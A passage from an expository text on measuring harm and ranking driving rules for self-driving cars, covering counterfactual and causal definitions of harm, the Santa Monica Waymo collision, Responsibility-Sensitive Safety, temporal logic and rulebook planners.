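The size of λ matters when the more harmful program is also the safer one overall. Suppose software C prevents nine human crashes and adds three, for a total of four. It scores 0.96 − 0.03λ, which is lower than A's 0.95 once λ exceeds one third. Choosing A then means accepting one more crash in every 100 conflicts, and whoever gets hurt in that crash could fairly object. A large λ can even rule out software that halves the number of crashes, since B scores below the human's 0.90 once λ exceeds about 1.7.

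Medicine often uses much stronger harm aversion than that. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with λ set as high as 100 because they think medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. The best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day, because a dose with 2% less effect on symptoms caused 90% less harm. With the same λ, a driving system would have to prevent more than 101 crashes for each one it added. Few people would want to wait for that if human drivers were killing thousands in the meantime, although the surveys of how much safety people demand suggest that some would.

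Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 one. An assistant that penalises variability never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. It treats market swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return, and it makes the trade if its harm penalty, λ, is large enough. Similarly, a car that penalised all danger equally might refuse useful trips on icy days, while a harm-averse one would compare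 the danger from its driving on the ice with the danger from a human driver's.

Nobody can observe harm defined in this way, because each conflict happens only once, with either a human or software driving. If all we know is that the human crashes in 10 out of 100 conflicts and the software in 5, the harm could be anything from 0 (the human would also have crashed in all 5) to 0.05 (the human would have avoided all 5). Getting a single figure requires a causal model, such as a simulation that replays each conflict with a realistic human driver, and the figure will be only as accurate as that simulated driver.

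### Why scoring outcomes is not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that no adjustment to the score a system learns from can replace counterfactuals in every setting. Their proof covers any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome that actually followed, including crash penalties and scores learned from human feedback. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm.

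The driving example illustrates the proof. Suppose engineers notice that software B adds crashes, so they count each crash under B as one and a half crashes. A system that chooses between the two programs will now pick A, as they intended. Then the fleet moves to a city where the roles are reversed, so A prevents eight of the human's ten crashes and adds three, while B prevents five and adds none. Both programs still crash in five conflicts out of 100. The score depends only on the choice and the outcome, and the crash rates have not changed, so the system still chooses A even if the engineers retrain it on local data. A different weighting would not help, because whichever program the score favours, there is a possible city in which that program adds crashes and the other does not.

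The general theorem requires that people care enough about outcomes that, for the default and two other actions, the best outcome of any one is better than the worst outcome of any other. This condition is mild because it fails only for someone who would, say, rather crash with A than arrive safely with B. The theorem also assumes a single decision by a single agent, and no hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that maximising U − λh with a positive λ never selects a strictly harmful action in any environment, provided the system knows the correct causal model.

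The theorem shows that a bad change of environment exists for every score, but not that a fleet is likely to encounter one. A system that always took the default action would be a trivial exception, since it would cause no harm by definition, but it would also prevent no crashes. The theorem also concerns the score, not what the network can represent. If engineers replayed every conflict with a simulated human and fed the result into the score, the theorem would no longer apply, because the score would then contain counterfactual information. Still, the theorem is a strong reason not to assume that a penalty that worked in one city has taught the system to avoid harm in general.

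### Causal harm and a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reject the idea of a default action. They compare how the person actually fared with a default utility, d, which is roughly how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. The default depends on the setting. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. An action harms a person if it meets the first two of these conditions, and strictly harms them if it meets all three:

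- H1: the person's actual utility is below d.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: the alternative would really have left the person at least as well off as the action did.

The word "caused" in H2 has a technical meaning that allows for backup causes. Beckers and colleagues borrow an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. Without the heart attack he would have died anyway, so by a simple counterfactual test it did him no harm. Their definition of causation allows an investigator to change the action while holding some of the actual facts fixed, such as the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. With that fact held fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. The same reasoning applies to a car that kills a pedestrian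 an instant before a second car would have.

In Beckers and colleagues' main driving case, Bob's automated car detects a stationary car on a highway 8 seconds before it would hit it. The system is designed on the assumption that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over after an alert, so it does not alert Bob and instead steers into the safety fence. Bob is hurt, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 1 to Bob being unhurt, 0.5 to the fence injury and 0 to the collision. They set d at 1 because Bob could expect to arrive unhurt.

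Suppose first that the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing. H1 holds because Bob's utility of 0.5 is less than 1. For H2, the investigator removes the swerve into the fence but keeps fixed the fact that Bob's car never hit the stationary one. Bob is then unhurt, so steering into the fence rather than doing nothing caused a mild injury rather than none. For H3, the investigator drops the fixed fact. If the car had done nothing, Bob would have hit the stationary car, with utility 0, which is worse than 0.5, so H3 fails. The car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

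Bob objects that the car should have alerted him, saying he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without a scratch. If he is right, adding "alert Bob" to the car's list of options changes the verdict. Alerting him would have led to a utility of 1, so H3 now holds and the car strictly harmed him. Because the same crash can get a different verdict when the list changes, the choice of options is very important in a legal dispute. A manufacturer could avoid a finding of strict harm by building a car with fewer options, unless a court or regulator insisted on including those a better-designed car would have had.

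The two accounts can be compared directly by allowing for doubt about Bob's skill. Suppose he had a 20% chance of getting round the stationary car and an 80% chance of hitting it. If the default action is to do nothing, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives steering into the fence a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.5. If the default is to alert Bob, the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. These figures seem sensible, because the fence is the better choice and the harm reflects the small chance that Bob would have avoided the car. But the harm penalty can lead to a worse decision. With λ above 3, the fence scores less than 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, while alerting Bob scores 0.2 and incurs no penalty because it is the default. The car would then hand control to Bob, who would probably crash. A high λ therefore protects people only if the default action is reasonable.

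### Measuring harm and the dispute over defaults

For choosing between interventions, a yes-or-no verdict is not enough. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, therefore give harm a size. Relative to an alternative that would have caused a better outcome o′, the harm of the actual outcome o is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

where u is utility. The total harm is the largest value over all the alternatives. The default utility acts as a ceiling, so depriving someone of a windfall they had no reason to expect does not count. Bob's harm comes to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It is the same whether or not the car could have alerted him, because H3 plays no part in the formula.

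Richens and colleagues object that this measure compares every action with the best one available in each individual case. By that standard their harmless treatment 1 becomes harmful, since some patients who die after it would have survived with treatment 2. In the driving example, software A fails to prevent five of the human's ten crashes and B fails to prevent two, so B would have avoided at least three of A's crashes. If an operator could have installed either program, A now causes harm in three to five conflicts out of 100. B causes harm in exactly as many, because both programs crash five times and any crashes they share count for neither. The measure therefore no longer distinguishes adding crashes from failing to prevent them. Beckers and colleagues sometimes weight the possible cases when they average over them, which can change these totals, but Richens and colleagues complain that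 it is unclear how to choose the weights.

Beckers and colleagues raise a good objection to the definition of Richens and colleagues, under which anyone who takes the default action causes no harm. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient's reaction is far worse than the original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but if the guidelines define the default, the harm is zero. Similarly, if investigators of the Tempe crash had taken the design of Uber's driving software as the default, the one-second delay in braking would by definition have done no harm to Elaine Herzberg.

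Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and does not have to be the recommended action. For the allergic patient, the right comparison is with no treatment, and for the Tempe crash it would presumably be with a car that braked at once. They also show that using a default utility can give the wrong result. If a thief takes Bob's money and a colleague then replaces it, Bob ends up as well off as he expected to be, so H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm under the definition.

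The reply resolves the logical objection but leaves a practical one. A company calculating harm for a safety report can usually find a default that makes the result look good, and the mathematics does not rule this out. Default utilities can be manipulated in a similar way. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about the default, and consider it useful that their definition forces people to make the disagreement explicit.

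They also question whether society should simply add up everyone's expected harm. Exposing 1,000 pedestrians to a one-in-1,000 chance of serious injury creates the same expected harm as exposing one road worker to certain serious injury, but most people would find the second much worse. A fleet that keeps driving into closed lanes similarly concentrates its risk on a small group of workers, although any one entry is far from certain to injure someone.

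The account of Richens and colleagues seems easier to use for developing software. It handles probabilities from the start, and in simple models it gives a formula that works for continuous quantities such as steering angles. Under the rival account of Beckers and colleagues, deciding whether harm occurred can require checking every combination of alternative actions and fixed facts. They expect real disputes to involve only a few variables. That is plausible for a court examining one crash, which also benefits from having the options written out, but much less plausible for a planner that compares thousands of trajectories a second.

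### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a stopped SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph school zone, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child reported minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it released that account in March.

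Waymo said that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports a model estimate that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the difference in speed matters a great deal to a child's safety.

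The phrase "in the same situation" compares the Waymo with an imaginary human driver in its position, already travelling at 17 mph when the child appeared. NHTSA opened its investigation with a different comparison in mind. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and states that the agency will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risk of the setting before any child appeared. He also observed in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones, but much worse safety records.

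A rough estimate from Waymo's figures suggests that the car would have stopped before reaching the child if it had been going 15 mph instead of 17 when she appeared, assuming the same distance and equally hard braking. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph, as the car did, takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225.

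A human would have needed to be driving even more slowly than the software to stop in time. If both brake at 7 m/s², the two impact speeds imply that Waymo's modelled human began braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car did. That human could have stopped from somewhere between 12 and 14 mph, depending on how long the software took to react. These estimates don't account for a slower car being further back when the child ran out, so the encounter might have gone differently or never happened.

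Suppose that the utility is 1 for no contact, 0.9 for a collision at 6 mph and 0.6 for a collision at 14 mph. These numbers are invented, but the pattern of results does not depend on them. The counterfactual account gives the following results for the Waymo's driving.

| Default driver | What would have happened | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive human at 17 mph | Hit at 14 mph | 0 | 0.3 |
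| Careful human who had slowed enough | No contact | 0.1 | 0 |
| Human with a 70% chance of having slowed enough, otherwise at 17 mph | No contact or hit at 14 mph | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With the mixed baseline, the child was on average slightly better off (by 0.02) with the Waymo, but the harm penalty reverses the ranking once λ exceeds about 0.3.

Under the account of Beckers and colleagues, whether the car harmed the child depends on which of its choices is being assessed. If the default utility is that of an unhurt child, H1 holds. For the braking, if the only alternative was to brake as late as a human would have, the outcome would have been worse, so H2 fails and the braking did no harm. For the speed, if 12 mph was an available option and would have prevented the collision, then driving at 17 mph meets all three conditions and strictly harmed the child. Waymo could argue for a lower default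 utility, on the ground that a child who runs out from behind an SUV cannot expect to escape unhurt. If d is set at 0.6, the utility of the outcome with an attentive human driver at 17 mph, H1 fails and the choice of speed no longer counts as harm. That argument seems hard to make near a school, where drivers know that children run into the road.

Both baselines are reasonable, but they suit different questions. To judge whether children are safer when Waymos replace human drivers, we should compare the car with the people who actually drive past that school. If most of them do 17 mph or more, Waymo's claim of a benefit may well be correct. But whether the software needs changing depends on what the car could have done, and it clearly could have slowed down. Being safer than the average human driver does not excuse harm that the company could have prevented by making the trip a few seconds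 longer.

Comparing drivers only from the moment a child appears also ignores how well they avoid conflicts in the first place. Suppose one system gets into 100 conflicts and crashes in five, while a more cautious one gets into 50 over the same distance and crashes in four. The cautious system has a higher crash rate per conflict, 8% against 5%, although it hits fewer people. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a reference model developed with TU Delft, as a benchmark for how a careful, competent human avoids collisions. Such a benchmark can settle the argument about Santa Monica only if it also covers how fast that human would have been driving before the hazard appeared.

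### Utilities, options and baselines

Both definitions require utilities, and it is not obvious whose they should be. Richens and colleagues use those of the "user", the person whom the system serves. In a robotaxi, the user would be the passenger, not someone outside the car like the child in Santa Monica. Beckers and colleagues usually take the view of the person who may have been harmed, though they allow exceptions for cases such as a parent who refuses a child ice cream. Neither definition provides a way to weigh a passenger's delay against a stranger's bruise, which a planner on a public road needs. Data alone also cannot determine λ, which expresses how much worse it is to cause an injury than to fail to prevent one.

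The options and the baseline also require human judgement, and the people who choose them often have an interest in the answer. In Bob's case, the answer depended on whether the car could have alerted him, and in the Santa Monica collision it depended on whether the imaginary driver had slowed down. A regulator could make it harder for companies to choose whatever suits them by requiring them to state their baseline and list of options before deployment, or to report harm against several baselines, including a driver who adjusts speed to the surroundings. People would still disagree about these choices, but a company could no longer choose its comparison after seeing the crash.

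Some unacceptable errors cause no harm under either definition. A car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone leaves the children exactly as well off as if it had waited. Expected harm, calculated in advance, does better because it includes the chance of hitting a child, but that chance may be tiny. Suppose it is one in 10,000, hitting a child lowers utility by 1, and waiting lowers the total utility of everyone in the queue by 0.0002. Passing the bus then has the higher expected utility, and the car will wait only if λ is greater than 1. Designers could raise λ or the penalty for hitting a child until the car waits in every case they test. They could also penalize the illegal pass itself, since U may depend on the action as well as the outcome, but then they would have written the stop-arm rule into the utilities by hand.

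## Driving rules ranked by priority

To use rules like the stop-arm law in a driving system, engineers have to state each one precisely enough for software to detect a breach, and decide which rule takes priority when two conflict. They also have to choose numbers that the law leaves open, such as what distance counts as too close.

### Blame and the following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that no one can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle of a busy highway cannot stop the vehicles around it from swerving into it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and that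 can make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

The legal duty of care requires only "reasonable care" and gives no numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues supply formulas for five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see well, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the car must keep a distance that is safe even if the car in front suddenly brakes hard:

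d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The safe distance is the distance the rear car needs to respond and stop, minus the distance the front car needs to stop, or zero if the result is negative.

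Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the safe distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

If it brakes at 6 m/s², the distance is

10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres

So the tolerated gap is either about two seconds or about one, depending on how hard the designers let the car brake.

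The figure for the front car's braking is also an assumption, because the rear car cannot measure how good another car's brakes are. If the front car braked at 10 m/s², about the limit on a dry road, a rear car that had left exactly 22 metres could hit it at about 28 km/h. Under RSS the rear car would not be to blame, because it had kept the required distance and responded as the rules require. The claim that an RSS car never causes a crash therefore depends partly on how RSS defines causing one. But allowing for any braking, however hard, would mean treating every vehicle ahead as already stationary, which would increase the gap to 47 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different values for ice or for cars with better brakes.

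The guarantee follows from the assumptions. While the gap is safe, the cars cannot be touching. When it becomes unsafe, the rear car must limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula ensures that it can do this without a collision. If the car stops, it may not move off until the gap is safe. Once the gap is safe, the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that this part of RSS rules out collisions between cars that behave as the model assumes.

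Mobileye argues that regulators need to define planning errors because these errors, unlike perception errors, have no ground truth. Two people who agree that there was a car ahead may still disagree on whether the software should have yielded to it. On a residential street lined with parked vehicles, the safest car would creep along in case a child rode out fast from between them. No human drives like that, so society already accepts some risk, and Mobileye wants regulators to specify how much.

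The dispute over the Waymo's speed in Santa Monica was about a number of this kind. RSS would have required someone to choose the assumptions before the collision, but it would not have shown which speed was right.

### Writing a rule in temporal logic

RSS consists of equations and definitions. As *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out, its rules are not in a formal logic, so nobody can mechanically derive what follows from them. For that, researchers often use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its two most useful operators are G, meaning "at every moment", and F, meaning "at some moment". The rule "for the next ten seconds, stay more than 1.5 metres from the cyclist" becomes

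G_[0,10] (distance(t) > 1.5)

and "reach the destination within ten minutes" becomes

F_[0,600] (at destination)

STL also defines a trajectory's robustness, which measures how well or badly it meets a rule. For the cyclist rule, robustness is the smallest value of distance(t) − 1.5 during the ten seconds. A car whose closest distance to the cyclist is 2 metres scores 0.5, and one whose closest distance is 0.9 metres scores −0.6. For an F rule, robustness is the largest value, because the condition has to hold at only one moment.

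Scoring a car only by its worst moment can give odd results. A car that comes within 0.9 metres of the cyclist once scores worse than one that repeatedly comes within 1.3 metres, although the cyclist might find the second car more frightening. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with overtaking. Two paths that stray equally far from the lane get the same score, even if one never returns to it. The paper therefore adds a term for how long the breach lasts.

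Measuring only how long a violation lasts is worse. When Halder and colleagues tried this in a simulation where the car had to make room for an ambulance, the car drove off the road and did not come back. The rules were the same as in the successful runs, and only the measure of how badly the car was breaking them had changed. Anyone who approves a set of driving rules therefore needs to check these measures too, although user studies cast doubt on whether people can read such formulas at all.

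### Rulebooks and the error value

A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. One rule can outrank another, have the same rank, or have no defined rank relative to it. Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, B violates some higher-priority rule more than A does. For example, a car may leave its lane to avoid hitting someone, because avoiding collisions outranks keeping to the lane.

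*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses a single number, the error value, to summarise how well a trajectory follows a rulebook. Each rule has a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and the error value is the sum of the weights of all the rules that the trajectory breaks. If four rules form a strict order, their weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule adds 8 to the error value, which is more than the 7 added by breaking all the others. In longer lists too, breaking one rule adds more than breaking every rule below it.

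Suppose a delivery truck has double-parked in a self-driving car's lane, and a solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. The car's rulebook has four rules: avoid collisions, don't cross the solid line, make progress, and keep the passengers comfortable. Avoiding collisions ranks first and comfort ranks last, but designers could put the other two in either order.

| Option | Rules broken | Error value if the line outranks progress | Error value if progress outranks the line |
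|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | Progress | 2 | 4 |
| Cross the line when the other lane is clear | Solid line | 4 | 2 |
| Cross into oncoming traffic and crash | Collision, solid line, progress | 14 | 14 |

If the rule against crossing the line ranks above making progress, the car waits for as long as the truck stays there. If progress ranks first, the car passes at the first safe opening, even if the truck driver is just getting back in. Most people would probably want something in between. Designers can keep progress first but count it as broken only after the car has been stuck for a certain time, such as a minute, though someone has to choose that time. The car then waits at first, and passes when it is safe if the truck still hasn't moved.

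Researchers also disagree on whether progress should rank above lane keeping. Chang and colleagues put progress near the bottom of their default ranking, so the car would wait behind a broken-down vehicle. Halder and colleagues illustrate their planner with such a vehicle and rank progress above lane keeping, so the car goes round it. In their larger test with 12 rules, however, they rank lane keeping above staying on schedule.

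### Comparing the ranking with human preferences

Chang and colleagues formalized 19 rules and sorted them into seven groups. They put safety-critical rules first, followed by rules about the road layout, such as staying on the correct side. They then compared the ranking with human preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 driving scenarios from the existing Reasonable Crowd dataset.

The ranking favoured the trajectory that people preferred in 80.9% of pairs, compared with 82.3% for a statistical model trained on the human answers. An individual annotator typically agrees with the overall preference about 84% of the time, so neither method had much room to improve. This is a good result for a ranking not fitted to the data. But the dataset could not be used to test the progress and comfort rules, so it gives no support for waiting behind the truck.

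The exact definition of each rule also mattered. In one variation, Chang and colleagues judged whether a car was on the correct side of the road by the position of its centre instead of its whole outline. This changed which option ranked higher in 69 pairs and lowered agreement by two percentage points.

People's priorities also depended on the situation. Chang and colleagues kept the safety-critical rules at the top and found the best order of the other groups for each scenario, which raised agreement to 86%. They tried every possible order of those groups, so resolving the remaining 14% of disagreements would require different rules or thresholds.

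In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default ranking favoured moves such as a lane change, to keep as far from them as possible, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people cared about who had closed the distance, in this case the pedestrians. If that is right, rulebooks need something like RSS's idea of blame, because distance alone does not show who created the danger.

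A ranking also helps testers sort failures by seriousness. Chang and colleagues ran two simple driving programs, one hand-written and one trained, through 227 simulated scenarios, varying details such as speeds to provoke mistakes. The programs broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the type of scenario, but these violations included drifting from the centre of the lane as well as crashing. In two runs of the same scenario, an oncoming car turned left across the tested car's path. The tested car hit it in one run and swerved onto the wrong side of the road in the other. Each run broke three rules, so the two are equally bad by a simple count, but the crash is worse under the ranking.

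### Planning the smallest violation

Engineers can also use a ranking to choose a path. Halder and colleagues designed a planner that takes over when the car cannot find a path that obeys all the rules. It looks for the path whose violations are least bad under the ranking. They recommend that a human operator or an automated check approve this path first, because its violations are intentional. If the path is rejected, the car carries out a fallback manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

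The planner divides the violations of each rule into levels and combines the levels into one score. In the example of the broken-down vehicle, collisions have one level of violation, lack of progress has six and leaving the lane has three. A collision adds 32 to the score, each progress level adds 4 and each lane level adds 1. These numbers are powers of two, chosen so that the worst violations of all the lower rules together add less to the score than one level of the rule above.

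| Path | Collision level | Progress level | Lane level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes it but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The usual alternative is to find the best result for the top rule, then the best result for the second rule that does not worsen the first, and so on. On 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, this method failed to find a path in 51.3% of cases and otherwise took 4.9 seconds on average. Halder and colleagues' method took 0.38 seconds and found almost equally good paths when both methods succeeded.

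In a detailed simulation of a busy intersection, Halder and colleagues' car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it. This was sensible driving, but it is only one example. The larger test measured whether the planner found paths with low scores, not whether people would accept those paths. Each plan also covered only the next three seconds, which is too short to decide how long to wait behind a truck. The planner has not yet been tested on a real car.

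### When nobody knows what a pedestrian will do

A planner has to choose a trajectory while other people's behavior is still uncertain. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends rulebooks to this situation by giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold. Only risk above the threshold counts as a violation. Different rules can have different measures, such as the average outcome or the worst case.

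In Wongpiromsarn's worked example, which uses invented probabilities, a car is travelling at 15 m/s and a group of pedestrians is on the sidewalk 25 metres ahead. The chance that someone will enter the road is at least one in 1,000, and it rises if the car slows down, because a pedestrian may think the car is yielding. The measure of a collision is the square of the impact speed.

| Car's action | Chance that someone enters the road | Chance of a collision | Average violation | Worst case |
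|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 15 m/s | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1% | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going, but move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions has top priority, followed by lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. If designers accept a collision risk of 0.1%, the best choice is to keep going, because it breaks no other rule. If they accept only a lower risk, the car should move over if they tolerate a deviation of 1 metre from the lane, and stop otherwise. Slowing down gently is on average worse than keeping going, but it is better in the worst case, and it is the best choice under some combinations of measure and threshold.

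The example shows that designers can agree completely on the ranking and still disagree about how the car should drive, because the ranking does not determine the thresholds for how much error they will accept. Wongpiromsarn sees an advantage in making these choices explicit, because developers can then explain to a regulator why the car chose one path over another. That explanation depends on accurate probabilities, though, and it is difficult to estimate how often pedestrians misread a slowing car.

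### Tiny breaches and rules with no order

Under strict priority, a tiny difference on an important rule can outweigh a huge difference on a lesser one. Halder and colleagues describe two paths that score 3.005 and 3.006 on the top rule, where lower is better. The first path ranks higher even if it scores 100 on the next rule and the other scores 2. A rule against any risk of collision, taken literally, would also keep the car parked.

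Defenders of rankings have two replies. Wongpiromsarn's thresholds treat all sufficiently small risks as equal, so lower-ranked rules can decide between plans. Halder and colleagues similarly group violations into levels. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h could count as the same level, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would count as a much worse one. These replies work, but designers have to choose the levels carefully. Halder and colleagues found that finer levels bring the planner closer to the strict ranking, which also makes it sensitive to trivial differences again. Coarse levels avoid that, but a small change in speed can still matter a great deal if it crosses the boundary between two levels.

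Neither reply helps if any breach of the top rule is serious by definition. Wongpiromsarn mentions a Tesla in Romania that swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and hit an oncoming car. If avoiding pedestrians strictly outranks avoiding vehicles, swerving is correct even if the pedestrian would only have been bruised and the people in the cars might die. Designers could put both kinds of collision under one rule and compare their severity, which Chang and colleagues measure by kinetic energy in both cases. But a pedestrian is much easier to injure than someone inside a car, so designers would need to decide how to weigh the two. Avoiding such weights is one of the main reasons to use a ranking.

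Leaving rules unranked causes a different problem, because the rulebook may not identify a best path when every available path breaks one rule or another. Designers might decline to rank the safety of property against the safety of animals, to use Wongpiromsarn's example, but a car that must violate one of them still has to do something. The error value always produces an answer, but sometimes for a bad reason. Suppose three minor rules rank below the animal rule and none below the property rule. The animal rule then has a weight of 8 and the property rule a weight of 1, even though nobody decided that animals matter more.

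Halder and colleagues avoid this by ranking every rule against every other. That makes the choice clear, but it forces designers to decide questions they may have left open for good reason. It is also a lot of work, since Chang and colleagues count more than 10^35 ways to order 19 rules. Their seven groups have only 5,040 strict orders, which is few enough for people to discuss the ones that matter.

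### Vague laws and missing rules

Traffic law seems an obvious source of rules, and researchers have translated parts of it into logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys logical versions of German highway rules, the Vienna Convention's provisions on overtaking and following distance, and rules for intersections. According to the survey, encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that researchers usually start with a small part.

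Some of the difficulty comes from the wording of the rules. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) encodes rules on junctions from the UK Highway Code. The Code uses "MUST" where breaking a rule is an offence, but much of it only advises drivers on what they "should" do or where they should "take extra care". Even a strict rule can contain a vague part. Software can easily check that a driver stopped at a stop sign, as the rule requires, but the driver must then wait for a "safe gap", which someone has to define before software can check it.

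Formulas like those in RSS can provide the definition, and STL can measure how far a car falls short of it. The result is precise, but it may not match what a court would decide. Sartor and colleagues keep some of the law's flexibility by separating detection from judgement. In their simulation, monitors record every possible violation, and a later step determines whether each one was punishable or fell under an exception. This suits an investigation after the event, but while driving, the car still has to determine whether an exception applies.

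Ranked rules handle many exceptions that nobody has listed. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo in Austin that swerved out of its lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it. A rule against hitting people that outranks lane keeping covers this case without a specific exception for fallen scooter riders. Halder and colleagues argue more generally that designers cannot list every combination of conflicting rules in advance, but that the planner can resolve conflicts as they arise.

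A ranking cannot make up for a missing rule. None of the 19 rules in *ScenicRules* mentions school buses, traffic lights or police officers. A car that passed a stopped school bus could get a perfect score as long as it kept its speed down and stayed far enough from everyone. Chang and colleagues do not claim their list is complete, and users can add rules to it. Adding the stop-arm rule and ranking it above getting out of a bus's way would address the wrong priority behind Waymo's violations, if the software recognised the bus and its stop arm.

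Someone has to think of a rule before it can be ranked, and language models might help. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that looks up the traffic laws relevant to a scene and uses a language model to interpret them. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system finds the law and uses the model to determine that the car should stop. This could reduce the work of encoding every law by hand and adapting it to each region. It would help less on a flooded road, where a car should stop whether or not any law requires it.

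## How training puts a cost on each error

A rule-based planner can check each path against its rules while the car is moving. A trained network's behaviour depends on the score that engineers used during training, so they have to express any view about which errors matter most as a number in that score.

For perception, the score is usually a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, so lower is better. Ordinary losses treat errors of equal size alike. Suppose a truck occupies the road from 8 to 12 metres ahead. One detector places it a metre too near and another a metre too far away. The usual measure of accuracy, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. Both detectors score 3/5, or 0.6, although the second error leaves the car a metre less to stop in than the planner calculated.

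### What an error would demand of the car

Criticality measures convert an error into the braking or steering it would require. Kaul and colleagues, who found that most perception errors are harmless, use a different braking measure for each kind of error. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment while the object went undetected. For a phantom object, they add up the speed the car would have lost by braking for it. The braking needed at each moment is

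a = (v − u)² / 2(R − (v − u)t)

where v is the car's speed, u is the phantom's apparent speed, R is the distance between them and t is the car's reaction time. A car travelling at 8 m/s towards a stationary phantom 20 metres away, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, would need to brake at about 1.8 m/s². Multiplying the average braking by the phantom's duration gives the speed lost. One phantom never called for more than 1.6 m/s², but it lasted 19 seconds and would have cost the car 26 km/h.

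Kaul and colleagues classed a missed object as in the safe zone if it required less than 2 m/s², and a phantom if it reduced speed by less than 1 m/s. In nuScenes, one of the study's two datasets of recorded driving, 70% to 84% of missed objects and 76% to 93% of phantoms were in the safe zone, depending on the detector and the type of vehicle.

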